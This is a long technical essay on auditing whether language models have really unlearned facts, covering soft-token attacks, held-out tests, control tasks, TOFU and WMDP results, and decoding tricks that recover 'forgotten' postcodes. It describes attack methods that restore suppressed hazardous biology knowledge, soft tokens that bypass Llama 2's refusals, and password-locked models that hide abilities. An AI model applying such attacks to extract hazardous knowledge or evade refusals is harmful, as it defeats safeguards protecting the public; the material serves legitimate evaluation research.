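The same arithmetic shows how little space an unlearned fact needs.

| Item | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| One of four multiple-choice options | $\log_2 4$ | 2 |
| One name from 1,000 equally likely ones | $\log_2 1000$ | 10 |
| A nine-digit number | $9 \times \log_2 10$ | 30 |
| 150 random characters from a set of 94 | $150 \times \log_2 94$ | 983 |
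| Measured capacity of one vector, Llama-3.1-8B | information gain | about 4,900 |

A nine-digit identity number uses less than 1% of one vector's capacity, so optimizing a single soft token toward the full answer can store the whole number in it. Chen and colleagues' random strings contained more than thirty times as many bits, and even they would use only about a fifth of the measured capacity.

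An affirmative target supplies almost no information about the answer. TOFU's fixed opening supplies zero bits about any particular answer, however much information the soft token can hold. The openings that Schwinn and colleagues used for the Harry Potter questions vary, and their grammar might reveal a bit or two, such as whether the answer is one name or several, but that is far less than the information in a name such as "Hogsmeade".

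Some information about the answer does enter later, when the researchers score the output. If a model gives the right answer in one reply with probability $p$, the probability that at least one of $n$ replies is right is at most $np$. Picking the best reply therefore adds at most $\log_2 n$ bits. This is 6.6 bits for 100 replies, and 11.6 bits for the 3,200 texts that an attack produces when it also decodes every intermediate layer.

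Suppose a model that knew nothing of Harry Potter would name the spider "Aragog" once in a million replies. Producing the name then takes about 20 bits of information. The scoring can account for at most 11.6 of them, so at least eight must have come from elsewhere, and the weights are the obvious source. A friend's name that the same model would guess once in a hundred replies takes only 6.6 bits, and a hundred attempts could account for all of them.

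The probabilities in this example are invented. $p$ should be measured on a model without the knowledge *under the same attack*, because the attack itself may change how a model guesses. The affirmative-target experiments didn't measure this.

### Why the number of soft tokens is too coarse

On these figures, Chen and colleagues' count of soft tokens could hardly have distinguished the models. If a TOFU answer is 50 tokens long, and a model never trained on it is about as uncertain about it as Llama is about a book, at three bits per token, the soft tokens have to supply about 150 bits. For a model that remembers the answer perfectly, they have to supply almost none. The difference is only 3% of what one vector can carry, so the count is one for both models.

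Chen and colleagues note that the random string they got from a single soft token is longer than any text in TOFU. The margin is much wider in bits than in characters, because random characters are far less predictable than a sentence about an author.

A language model can reproduce a text from one vector even after most of its layers are removed. Tarasov and colleagues cut Llama-3.1-8B down to the first of its 32 layers and briefly trained it to repair the damage. Most of what the full model had learned was gone, but one vector could still make it reproduce 97 tokens on average, about twice the length of the TOFU answer in the example above. With two layers the figure was 184, and with four it was 400.

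*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) reports that soft prefixes can effectively steer even untrained networks. An older study, *Probing via Prompting* (2022), controlled for this. It tuned prefixes to bring out what GPT-2 had learned about language, then did the same on a copy with random weights. The random copy did much better than chance but barely better than always choosing the most frequent label, which suggests that the prefix encoded which label that was. Any above-chance performance in such a copy comes from the tuning, so comparing it with the real model's result shows how much of that result tuning alone can't explain.

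### Where soft prompts fail

Soft tokens cannot do everything that new weights can do. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) gives a theoretical example: a transformer and two training examples that no soft prompt, however long, can make it reproduce, although adjusting its weights would be enough to memorise both. If soft tokens could do everything that new weights can, no attack with frozen weights would be informative.

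It is difficult to make the same soft prompt work for two inputs. The prompt can change what the model attends to, but the frozen weights determine how it combines with each input, and a prompt that works for one input may spoil the output for the other. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) proves that the number of items a transformer can memorise through a prompt grows at most linearly with the prompt's length. It also proves that there is a limit to how much new information a prompt of any length can add.

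*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* gives an example of such a failure. Suppose a network has been trained to predict the tosses of coins with every possible bias. No soft prefix can make it predict optimally when the coin is always one of two known kinds. The weights fix how the network updates its expectations, and the prefix can only change the expectations it starts with.

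These limits don't protect a model from an individual attack with a full-answer target, because the soft tokens only have to produce one short text from one input. The limits begin to matter when one small soft prompt has to work for many questions.

### Counting only the bits the model lacks

Soft tokens are too large a unit for measuring how much of the answer they carry, so an auditor might instead count the bits needed to specify the answer, given the model's own prediction. What follows is reasoning, not an experimental result.

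The simplest version doesn't work, because for a short answer the vector can remove nearly all of the model's uncertainty, which makes the information gain practically equal to the uncertainty before the attack. That uncertainty is the ordinary loss on the answer, which an auditor can compute without soft tokens and which gradient ascent is designed to raise. Suppose a fine-tuned model gives an answer a probability of 0.9, a model never trained on the fact gives it one in a thousand, and the unlearned model gives it one in a billion. The uncertainty is then about 0.15, 10 and 30 bits respectively. By this measure the unlearned model appears to hold less information about the fact than a model that never saw it, even if unlearning only lowered the answer's probability.

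A better test would try to recover many answers with one soft prompt that can carry only a small number of bits. Suppose a model never trained on a set of 400 facts would need ten more bits to produce each one. If unlearning has really removed the facts, and they have nothing in common, a soft prompt has to supply about 4,000 bits to restore them all. If unlearning has only suppressed them in a similar way, one adjustment might restore most of them at once, and the number of bits it needs would hardly depend on the number of facts.

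An auditor could therefore limit the soft prompt to 500 bits, for example by allowing only a few numbers to change and rounding them coarsely. Even if the optimization target contained the complete answers, such a prompt could inject only about 50 of the facts. If the model produced 300, most of them would have come from its weights. Before applying the method to an unlearned model, the auditor could test whether it distinguishes TOFU's fine-tuned models from those never trained on the facts.

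The invented authors' biographies resemble one another, so a shared prompt would convey their style and some common patterns even to a model never trained on them, and the auditor would have to subtract that effect. A failed search would also prove little, because the optimiser might have missed a suitable prompt.

Damage to the model's other abilities might offer a separate clue. Tarasov and colleagues placed a vector that stored a passage in front of the passage itself and asked Llama-3.1-8B to choose the best of four continuations. Its accuracy fell from 62% to 41%, even though the full text was still in the prompt. On a test that required written answers, the score dropped almost to zero. A random vector in the same position did little harm. When the researchers blocked the model's attention to the vector that stored the passage in the first several layers, accuracy returned to normal,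 but the model could no longer reproduce the passage.

Soft tokens that only prepare a model for a subject might do less of this kind of harm than soft tokens that store a text. If so, an auditor could try to tell them apart by comparing the model's answers to unrelated questions with and without the soft tokens. But Tarasov and colleagues stored whole passages, and a name or a nine-digit number may take up too little of the vector to cause noticeable damage.

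## Whether the attack works on new questions, and against which comparison

Soft tokens optimised on one set of questions cannot contain the answers to another set, because those answers were never optimisation targets. If the same tokens bring out correct answers to held-out questions (ones not used in the optimisation), the model must have produced those answers from its weights or by guessing. This holds even when the optimisation targets are full answers, so a held-out test is the simplest safeguard against answer-forcing.

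Holding out questions fails as a safeguard if a question used for optimisation reveals the answer to a held-out one. For example, an attacker might optimise soft tokens on "How did her father's bakery influence Elena Marsh's novels?" and hold out "What was the job of Elena Marsh's father?" The soft tokens could then encode the held-out answer. Splitting the questions by author, so that no author appears in both sets, prevents this.

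### New questions about Harry Potter

Schwinn and colleagues divided their 55 Harry Potter questions in two, optimised universal soft tokens on one part and tested them on the other. The best of twelve settings answered 28.6% of the held-out questions, compared with 30.9% when the attack used the same questions for both purposes. Their percentages correspond to these numbers of correct answers:

| Questions used / held out | Layers decoded | 1 soft token | 5 soft tokens | 20 soft tokens |
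|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 / 28 | last | 4 (14.3%) | 2 (7.1%) | 2 (7.1%) |
| 27 / 28 | all | 5 (17.9%) | 4 (14.3%) | 4 (14.3%) |
| 13 / 42 | last | 10 (23.8%) | 4 (9.5%) | 3 (7.1%) |
| 13 / 42 | all | 12 (28.6%) | 7 (16.7%) | 7 (16.7%) |

Twelve correct answers out of 42 give a 95% confidence interval of about 17% to 44%. This interval does not account for the result being the best of twelve settings, and most of the others did much worse.

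The attack succeeded on 12 of 42 test questions after training on 13 questions, but on only 5 of 28 after training on 27. This is surprising because Schwinn and colleagues attribute the success of shared vectors to training on many questions, which they say prevents overfitting. However, the difference is only about one standard error, and the two splits have different test questions, so it may be due entirely to chance.

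The held-out test shows that the soft tokens work on questions they were not fitted to. It adds less to the case that they aren't supplying the answers themselves, because the target texts were openings without answers and gave the soft tokens almost nothing to carry over. The test also doesn't show that the soft tokens work better than repeated sampling, since 100 tries per question without them had already answered 27.8% of the full set.

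The same kind of transfer was far stronger against safety training. When Schwinn and colleagues optimised shared soft tokens on half of a set of harmful requests, Llama 2 complied with 91.6% of the other half. Refusal may be a single behaviour that one adjustment can disable for nearly every request. The attack was less effective on the Harry Potter model, but the original model had answered only 34.5% of the questions, which left little room for a larger effect.

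On TOFU, the attack's ROUGE scores on held-out questions were between 0.46 and 0.52, compared with 0.26 to 0.28 without an attack. (The appendix also gives 0.41 as the highest score, which contradicts its own table.) Attacks tested on the same questions they were optimised on scored 0.49 to 0.54, so scores were only slightly lower on new questions. But ROUGE measures word overlap, which is as poor a guide to recovered facts here as before, and the 40 questions concern only two authors.

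### Continuing the book

Schwinn and colleagues also tried to extract the first Harry Potter book from a Llama 3 model that had not unlearned anything. They gave the model the first sentence of a pair from the book, with an instruction that named the book, and the model had to produce the second. They optimised one shared set of soft tokens on 527 pairs to make the second sentences likely, then tested it on 100 other pairs. The soft tokens raised the ROUGE-1 F1 score on the test pairs from 0.11 to 0.22.

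This time the targets were real sentences from the book. The vectors could learn patterns from 527 of them, such as the usual sentence length, the past tense, the main characters' names and how often the word "said" appears. Learning these patterns raises word overlap without any memory of the test sentences.

Length alone could account for the result. If two texts of $a$ and $b$ words share $m$ words, then

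$$F_1 = \frac{2m}{a+b}$$

Suppose the correct sentence has 15 words. A 100-word continuation that contains six of those words scores 0.10, while a 15-word continuation that contains only three scores 0.20. Soft tokens that made the model stop after one sentence could double the score even if the model matched fewer words.

The average also doesn't show how the scores of individual sentences changed. If the model had reproduced 12 of the 100 test sentences word for word and the rest had stayed at 0.11, the average would be 0.22, and the verbatim sentences would be strong evidence of memorised text. A slight improvement on every sentence could give the same average but would be almost no evidence of memorisation.

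Two easy checks could distinguish memory of the text from imitation of its style. One is to score each continuation against a different test sentence, since imitation of the author should match a wrong sentence about as well as the right one. The other is to repeat the experiment on Harry Potter fan fiction published after the model was trained, where a similar rise would have to come from style.

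### Sixty-five unlearned models

Che and colleagues ran a much larger held-out test on the biology questions of WMDP, using universal attacks to rule out answer-forcing. In one attack they placed the optimised words between the question and its four options, because a search that used the options might have leaked them into the prompt.

Five of their eleven attacks used ordinary text. Two used gradients to search for effective tokens, one searched for tokens to which the model assigned high probability, one had a second language model write and improve a suffix, and one was a handwritten prefix that presented the questions as an answer key checked by experts. The other six, which altered the model's internals, were the soft-token attack, a similar change to the activations at layer 5, the removal of 15% of the weights, and three kinds of fine-tuning.

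To compare the unlearning methods, the researchers computed a score that rewards a fall on WMDP and penalises any loss of general ability:

$$\text{unlearning score} = \frac{\text{fall on WMDP} - \text{fall in general ability}}{\text{original WMDP score} - \text{chance}}$$

A score of 1 means chance performance on the hazardous questions and no other damage. The table gives the best saved model from each method.

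| Unlearning method | No attack | Best text attack | Best tampering attack | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.17 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.84 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 0.73 |
| Representation noising | 29% | 30% | 65% | 0.78 |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.95 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.96 |
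| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.09 |
| PullBack & proJect | 31% | 32% | 64% | 0.85 |
| None (original Llama 3) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.00 |

For five of the eight methods, the best text attack raised the score by only one or two points. With just under 1,300 questions, a score near 25% has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so gains of that size are mostly noise. An evaluator who used only text would have concluded that these methods had worked.

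The tampering column gives only an upper limit on how well soft tokens worked, because it also includes fine-tuning. Fine-tuning gave the clearest evidence that the knowledge had survived. A single weight update on 64 excerpts from harmless biology papers raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. That is about 300 questions, far more than a model could learn to answer from one step on harmless text. Tamper Attack Resistance was robust, but the model it produced wrote so poorly that this is not much of an achievement.

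The evidence for soft tokens is less direct because it rests on their tendency to succeed on the same models as text attacks. Che and colleagues weighted each model by its unlearning score when they measured this correlation. They caution that the models are not independent, so they treat the very small p-values only as a rough guide.

The weighting matters because gains from even two unrelated attacks would rise together across the stages of unlearning. The later a model is saved, the further its score has fallen and the more any attack could restore. Weighting reduces this problem without removing it, because early models have unlearning scores near zero and hardly count. Correlating the attacks among fully unlearned models only would be a cleaner test, but it would leave eight or nine data points.

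The soft-token attack's results also agreed less with those of new text attacks. The UK AI Security Institute tried its own unpublished text attacks on the models without revealing them to the researchers who had built the models. Removing weights and fine-tuning on unrelated text still clearly predicted which models would be vulnerable, but Che and colleagues no longer list the soft-token attack among the predictors. The stronger of two kinds of fine-tuning matched or beat the best of the original five text attacks on 64 of the 65 models, and matched or beat the institute's attacks on 60.

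Soft tokens did help when combined with text attacks. The researchers used the results of three other attacks to predict each model's worst result under text attacks, and the set with the smallest average error was two text attacks and the soft-token attack. The soft-token attack is useful to an evaluator mainly because it fails in different cases from the others.

### What a shared soft prompt can still teach

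Making a universal soft prompt involves a small amount of training. Che and colleagues optimised theirs on 64 questions with known answers, much as one would tune a prompt for any other task. The prompt can't contain the answers to other questions, but it can convey whatever those questions have in common with the 64.

The questions share a format, among other things. An unlearned model might ignore the instruction to choose a letter, or choose "A" every time, and a soft prompt could correct either habit. On questions with four options, though, this would only bring the model back to 25% accuracy. To score higher, the model has to favor right options over wrong ones.

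Cues in the questions are harder to rule out. If the longest option were correct in 40% of cases, a prompt that made the model pick the longest option would raise its score from 25% to 40% without any knowledge of biology. The original Llama 3 gained little under any attack, which suggests that neither format nor cues add much for a model that already knows the subject. A model without that knowledge might benefit from cues far more. Measuring this requires a model that never learned biology, and none exists for WMDP.

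Open-ended questions raise the same doubt. Soft tokens optimised on ten invented authors could teach a model which professions, birthplaces and prizes are common among authors in this set. Its guesses about an eleventh author would then improve, and some would be right.

### Control tasks

Researchers who study what language models represent internally have also faced this difficulty. If a probe (a simple classifier) can predict a property of a word from a model's activations, the activations may contain that property, or the probe may have learned the task from its training examples. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured the difference by giving every probe a second task with arbitrary labels.

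Their main example was sorting words into 45 grammatical classes, such as singular nouns. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random class, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred. The model could not have learned these labels from ordinary text, so a probe had to memorise them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

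| Probe | Real classes | Random classes | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes look equally good on the real classes alone. The control task shows that the probe with 1,000 hidden units could have learned nearly anything, so its 97.3% is poor evidence about the model. On a second task, predicting which word another word depends on, a probe of the same kind did slightly better with random labels than with real ones.

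Soft tokens optimised without limits towards full answers resemble the largest probe. Chen and colleagues' random strings serve as a control task, and the attack did as well on it as on the real task. In the last row of the table, cutting the probe's hidden layer to ten units removed much of its ability to memorise but almost none of its accuracy. A tighter limit on the soft prompt might likewise reduce memorisation in an audit without losing much accuracy. But Hewitt and Liang also found that dropout, the most popular way of restraining a probe, didn't reliably help, so an auditor has to test a limit before trusting it.

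*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for a baseline but objects that control tasks are unnatural because they fix a random label for each word. "Love", for example, can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but the control task always gives it the same class. *Probing via Prompting* found another problem when it tested a probe that works much like a soft prompt. The probe scored 74.48% on randomly assigned classes, which would make it the least selective probe tested, although a comparison with an untrained model had suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the high score to activations that identify the word, which helps with any task defined word by word, even a random one. The control score therefore depends on the model as well as the probe.

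Researchers still use control tasks despite these objections. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents them as the way to judge a probe, and newer studies design them with more care. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a chain of reasoning would let a model recover an answer. Activations from early in the chain succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore shuffled the real labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main comparison did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

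Soft-token audits could use that shuffle, swapping answers between questions of the same kind so that, for example, one author is given another's birthplace. This produces false answers with the same wording, length and general plausibility as the true ones. Comparing true answers with strings of random characters reveals little, because the two differ in so many ways.

### The comparisons a sound test needs

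The most important comparison is with the same attack on a model that never had the facts. That model's score measures what the attack achieves through guessing, cues, style and forced answers combined, so if the unlearned model scores higher, the difference must come from something else. Chen and colleagues made this comparison for individual attacks with full answers, and it showed that the attacks were forcing answers. The same nine models could be used to make the comparison on held-out questions.

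TOFU offers both a never-trained and a retrained model for comparison. The retrained model was trained on the other invented authors, so like the unlearned model, it has learned the style of the biographies and the sort of facts they contain. This makes it the stricter comparison, because if an auditor used only the never-trained model, the unlearned model's better guesses could be mistaken for remembered facts. The auditor has to optimise new soft tokens for each model, with the same settings, because vectors fitted to one model's weights may fail on another for reasons unrelated to knowledge.

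Optimising towards false answers tests whether an attack's success depends on the answer being true. If an individual attack produces a swapped birthplace as easily as the real one, its success with the real one is no evidence that the model remembers it. With universal attacks, an auditor can also optimise the shared soft tokens on swapped answers and then ask the held-out questions. If the model now answers those correctly, the soft tokens must have worked by preparing it for the subject, since every fact in their targets was false.

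The comparison should include the unlearned model under attack, the retrained model under attack, the unlearned model without soft tokens, and a run that supplies the opening of the answer but no soft tokens. Each condition should have the same number of replies per question, whether one or a hundred, and the scorer should decode the same layers for all of them.

Finally, the auditor needs a model known to hold the facts but not reveal them. Without one, a failed attack could mean either that the facts are gone or that the attack is weak. Che and colleagues mention research on "password-locked" models, which are trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. Testing the attack on a TOFU model locked in this way would show how many hidden facts it can find when all of them are present.

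### An invented set of results

Suppose an auditor takes TOFU's largest forget set, which has 400 questions about 20 authors. The auditor optimises a universal soft prompt on the full answers for ten of the authors, then asks the 200 questions about the other ten, with one reply per question. The following table gives the percentage of correct answers in four imaginary audits. *All its figures are invented.*

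| Audit | Unlearned, no attack | Unlearned, optimised questions | Unlearned, held-out questions | Retrained, held-out questions | Unlearned, held-out questions, swapped answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | 97% | 60% | 9% | 20% |
| B | 6% | 97% | 60% | 9% | 57% |
| C | 6% | 97% | 31% | 30% | 28% |
| D | 6% | 97% | 8% | 9% | 7% |

The first two columns of figures are the same in every row. A study without held-out questions or a comparison model would have only those columns, so the four audits would look identical.

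In audits A and B, the unlearned model scores 51 points higher than the retrained one on the held-out questions. Guessing and learned style should have helped both models about equally, so the unlearned model's weights must still hold many of the facts. The last column shows that false targets do nearly as well as true ones in B, which means that the soft prompt only had to bring up the subject. In A, false targets remove most of the effect, perhaps because they teach the model to give wrong answers about authors in general.

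In Audit C, the attack raises the unlearned model's score on new questions from 6% to 31%. Under the same attack, the retrained model reaches 30%, although it was never trained on those authors. The attack has taught both models to guess well, which would look like recovered knowledge if a researcher tested only the unlearned model.

In audit D, the soft tokens force the answers they were optimised for and recover nothing else, so the facts may be gone. But if the same attack also scored 8% on the password-locked model, the result would show only that the attack doesn't work.

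The comparison models also allow a rough estimate of how much survived. Let $s$ be the unlearned model's score on the held-out questions, $g$ the retrained model's score and $k$ the score on the locked model, which holds everything. If a share $r$ of the facts remains, and the attack finds a remaining fact as often as it finds one in the locked model, then $s = rk + (1-r)g$, and so

$$r = \frac{s-g}{k-g}$$

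With $k = 85\%$, audit A gives $r = 0.51/0.76$, or about two thirds of the facts. The assumption is strong, since unlearning may make facts harder to recover than a password does. If so, the true share is higher.

Even with 200 questions, the one-point difference in audit C has a standard error of about 4.6 points, so the unlearned model's true advantage could be as large as ten points. Comparing the models question by question and repeating the audit with other splits of the authors would narrow the range.

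### Audits proposed in 2026

Several proposals from 2026 build such comparisons into other kinds of audits, based on losses, probabilities and activations. The most similar is *Deletion You Can Check*, in which Gulati and Wunder (2026) test their measure before using it to judge any unlearning method. They use a common measure of how well a model's loss separates the deleted records from records it was never trained on, where 0.5 means no separation. A retrained model should score about 0.5, and they discard the measure if its average falls outside 0.45 to 0.55.

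The measure passed on a set of scientific papers. On a set of books, it gave 0.257 for one retrained model and as little as 0.122 for another, although neither had seen the deleted books in fine-tuning. Even a perfect deletion would therefore have looked like a failed one. The likely reason is that the deleted books had been in the original pretraining data and the supposedly comparable unseen books had not. When Gulati and Wunder replaced the unseen books with books that came from the same source as the deleted ones but had been left out of fine-tuning, the score of 0.257 rose to 0.523.

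They also check how far a model drifts without any deletion, by repeating the training with different random choices and by applying a routine update. A method passes only if, in a single model, the deleted records look unseen, the loss has moved at least half as far as retraining would move it, results on the retained records have barely changed, and general performance has held up. They tried versions of three unlearning methods, and none passed.

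Chen and colleagues' count of soft tokens would fail a similar entry test, because it doesn't distinguish a model that knows the facts from one that never saw them.

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, use probes to compare unlearned models with a retrained one. They train one probe on the original model's activations and another on the unlearned model's, both to predict whether a text belongs to the forget set, and estimate how much of this information the two models share. On TOFU, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model retained 0.41 bits after gradient ascent, 0.26 after NPO and 0.08 after RMU. The retrained model retained 0.002 bits, which is close to zero, as it should be.

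Their estimate is a lower bound, so a high value is more informative than a low one. It also measures information about whether a text was in the forget set, not about what the text said, so 0.41 bits is not a measure of how many facts the model remembers. The low value for RMU calls for some caution because Che and colleagues recovered much of an RMU model's WMDP score. The data differ, but other methods may still find information that a simple probe can't.

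In each run of *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) randomly choose half of the candidate data, train a model on it together with the retain set, and then make the model unlearn it. The other half is never used in training and serves as the comparison. An auditor who sees only the final model guesses which data it was trained on. If unlearning is perfect, the guesses are no better than a coin toss. The more often they are right, the larger the difference the auditor can prove between the unlearned model and one retrained without the data.

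Methods with a mathematical guarantee that applied to the model passed this test on an image classifier, while most methods without one failed badly. Results did not carry over across kinds of data. Gradient ascent followed by further training left obvious traces in the image classifier but almost none in a small model trained on Shakespeare. The procedure requires dozens of rounds of training and unlearning, which is feasible for models of that size and for fine-tuning on TOFU, but not for pretraining a large model.

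A soft-token audit could use the same idea within one model. The auditor would invent 40 authors, train the model on a random 20, have it unlearn them, and then attack questions about all 40 with the same soft prompt. The 20 authors left out of training would be the baseline. The weights, the damage from unlearning and the soft prompt would be the same for both groups, so none of these could explain a difference between them.

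Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, show how to test such a difference without assuming anything about its distribution. They measure how much unlearning changes an image classifier's internal response to deleted images and to an equal number of retained images, matched by class when the request concerns individual images. They then shuffle the labels "deleted" and "retained" many times and recompute the gap between the two groups. The original gap counts only if it is larger than nearly all of the shuffled ones. In the audit of 40 authors, one would shuffle the "unlearned" labels between authors, keeping all the questions about each author together.

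Audits also create an incentive to train models to score well on them. In *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026) propose that a developer prove deletion by comparing the probabilities that the original and unlearned models give to each answer. The probabilities should fall for the forget set and stay the same for the retain set. If an unlearning method doesn't separate the two sets clearly enough, they train the model further, using the audit score as the training objective, until the separation is clear.

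They regard this as a way to give users evidence by design, and it does produce the intended score. But gradient ascent also lowers the probability of an answer when it suppresses a fact without removing it, and a developer who trains on the score can get the same drop without removing anything more. Their system also draws its replies from the original model and filters out those that the audit would flag, so the original weights remain in use. Developers could prepare for soft-token audits in a similar way if they knew the test in advance. The auditor should therefore choose the held-out questions, the false answers and the starting vectors only after the developer has handed over the model.

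## Recovering the knowledge without supplying the answer

An auditor can test an unlearned model without soft tokens, by prompting it with ordinary text or changing the rule for choosing tokens. If the model produces a fact and the test contained no part of it, then either the weights hold the fact or the model guessed it. How much text a soft token can store is then irrelevant. But several published attacks that seem to leave out the answer include part of it, so the details of each attack matter.

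### The least likely characters

Hu and colleagues used facts that are very hard to guess. They invented 400 people and gave each a year of birth, a blood type, a Canadian postcode and a nine-digit social insurance number. They trained DeepSeek-7B, a downloadable language model, on 6,400 questions and answers about these people until it reproduced every answer word for word, and they repeated the work with Qwen3-8B. They then made the model unlearn one kind of fact at a time, for 20 people with birth years and blood types and for five with postcodes and insurance numbers.

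The experiments covered five unlearning methods: gradient ascent, gradient difference, training to answer "I don't know", NPO, and gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's output probabilities on the retain set.

The auditor in this study knows the unlearning method, the questions and the form of the answers, but not the values. The input is a question followed by the opening of its answer, such as "Taylor Zimmerman's address postcode is". A Canadian postcode alternates letters and digits, so the auditor considers only letters at the first, third and fifth positions and only digits at the others. Among these the auditor picks the *least* likely one each time. Hu and colleagues call this restricted inverse greedy decoding, and they compare it with picking the most likely allowed character. Zimmerman's invented postcode was N5J2E7:

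| Unlearning method | Ordinary reply | Most likely allowed characters | Least likely allowed characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | a row of eights | X8X8X8 | G5J2E7 |
| Gradient difference | a row of zeros | A8A6P1 | N5J2E7 |
| Gradient ascent with penalty | a string of digits | J7B1B1 | N5J2E7 |
| "I don't know" | a refusal | N5J2E3 | R3R9P3 |
| NPO | J2M1N4 | J2M1N4 | N3N3P2 |

For gradient ascent with the penalty, Hu and colleagues write that they recovered nearly 97% of the forgotten postcodes. Their measure counts mismatched characters, so 97% is the average share of characters that were right, not the share of postcodes recovered in full. Five people and four phrasings of the question make 20 answers, or 120 characters. About four of those characters must have been wrong, so even if each error fell in a different answer, 16 of the 20 answers were completely correct.

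A postcode of three letters and three digits has $26^3 \times 10^3$ possible values, about 17.6 million, so it contains about 24 bits of information. The auditor supplied the format but none of those bits. Random guessing would get about 7% of the characters right and would almost never produce a whole postcode correctly.

Hu and colleagues also ran the test on a retrained model, a comparison that most work on soft tokens lacks. Picking the least likely characters did not change the retrained model's errors on postcodes and insurance numbers, and changed its errors on the other two kinds of record only slightly.

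### Why the bottom of the ranking gives the answer away

Suppose training could adjust the logits directly. One step of gradient ascent on the right token $c$, with step size $\eta$, would change them like this:

$$z_c \leftarrow z_c - \eta\,(1-p_c) \qquad\quad z_j \leftarrow z_j + \eta\,p_j \;\text{ for every other token } j$$

Each step of gradient ascent lowers the right token's score and raises all the others. The score falls fastest once the token is already unlikely, because its probability $p_c$ is then near zero and each step lowers the score by almost the full $\eta$. The right digit's score therefore keeps falling even after it is the lowest. In a retrained model, the right digit would be the least likely of the ten about one time in ten, but after enough gradient ascent it is the least likely nearly every time.

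More unlearning can make the records easier to recover. When Hu and colleagues tracked a model during gradient difference training, its ordinary replies got steadily worse while its least likely characters came steadily closer to the true records. Some settings resisted the test, such as gradient ascent with the penalty at a high learning rate, but that model had also lost nearly everything it should have kept.

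This shows that the weights contain the postcodes, but not that the original memory survived. Gradient ascent trains on the true answers to make them less likely, so it could store them in a model that had never learned them. One could check this by running gradient ascent with the real postcodes on the retrained model, then reading its least likely characters. If these spelled out the postcodes, gradient ascent would have stored them. The difference hardly matters to the person whose postcode it is, and in either case a model that ranks the postcodes last isn't behaving like a retrained one.

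Training to answer "I don't know" allows a firmer conclusion, because it replaces the true answers with refusals and never uses them. Whatever the auditor recovers must come from the original training. Here the right approach is to pick the *most* likely allowed characters, which lowered the average error on all four kinds of record:

| Record | DeepSeek, ordinary reply | DeepSeek, allowed characters only | Qwen3, ordinary reply | Qwen3, allowed characters only |
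|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood type | 85% | 10% | 85% | 40% |
| Year of birth | 82% | 3% | 57% | 8% |
| Postcode | 47% | 13% | 100% | 30% |
| Insurance number | 53% | 33% | 62% | 27% |

The model had learned a new way to begin its replies and still ranked the old answers first, or close to it.

Both ways of reading the ranking mostly failed against NPO. NPO pushes an answer down less as the answer becomes less likely, so the right characters may have stopped in the middle of the ranking, where nothing distinguishes them. Hu and colleagues didn't test that explanation. NPO's error on birth years, 50 to 55%, is about what guessing would give, because two years picked at random between 1975 and 2005 differ by about ten on average, and the measure treats a difference of 20 years as an error of 100%. Hu and colleagues instead regard the result as a sign of incomplete unlearning.

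A wider search, which kept the $N$ most likely sequences and scored the best of them, did find a trace of the postcodes. From $N = 10$ upwards, it came closer to the true postcode than the best of $N$ random guesses. However, the baseline was random guessing, not the retrained model. A model trained on hundreds of other postcodes may have learned which characters are common, which could help it beat random guessing. The evidence is also weak because the forget set contained only five people.

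### Reminding the model of the question

Zhang and colleagues restored answers by repeating words from the question. To find the words that matter, they removed each token $x_i$ of a question $x$ in turn and measured how much less likely the answer $y$ became:

$$C(x_i, y) = \log P(y \mid x) - \log P(y \mid x \text{ without } x_i)$$

The researchers identified which words in the question the original model relied on, using log-probabilities averaged over the answer's tokens. When unlearned models answered wrongly, they had often stopped relying on those words. The researchers then added a line such as "Your answer should focus on How, Northern" to the question and had the unlearned model answer with greedy decoding.

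They tested BBC news articles collected after August 2023, the Harry Potter books and the biology questions of WMDP. One of their methods, the task vector, trains a copy of the model further on the forget set and subtracts the resulting change from the original weights. The table gives the share of lost answers that came back:

| Unlearning method | News | Harry Potter | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
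| Gradient ascent with retain-set training | 27.7% | 42.9% | 60.3% |
| Gradient ascent with penalty | 38.7% | 22.5% | 49.3% |
| NPO with retain-set training | 73.1% | 26.5% | 48.6% |
| NPO with penalty | 69.2% | 28.2% | 39.6% |
| Task vector | 83.3% | 50.0% | 65.2% |
| RMU | 9.5% | 14.3% | 63.4% |

Without the added line, sampling several replies recovered on average 34% of the lost answers on news, 15% of those on Harry Potter and 31% of those on biology.

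The added line contains no part of the answer, but the researchers tried many combinations of key words and counted a question as recovered if any of them worked. Five key words have 31 combinations, so choosing the one that works can supply up to five bits of information about the answer. Picking one option out of four takes only two bits, so the biology column is weak evidence that the model kept the knowledge. This is much less of a problem for the news questions, which have open answers such as a name, a date or a sum of money. A run that emphasised randomly chosen words, or one on a model that never saw the articles, would have shown how many correct answers come from repeated attempts alone.

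Prompts that lead the model through a chain of reasoning have had similar success. *Step-by-Step Reasoning Attack* (2025) reports that 62.5% of its prompts recovered Harry Potter facts from a Llama model treated with Eldan and Russinovich's unlearning method.

### Searched suffixes

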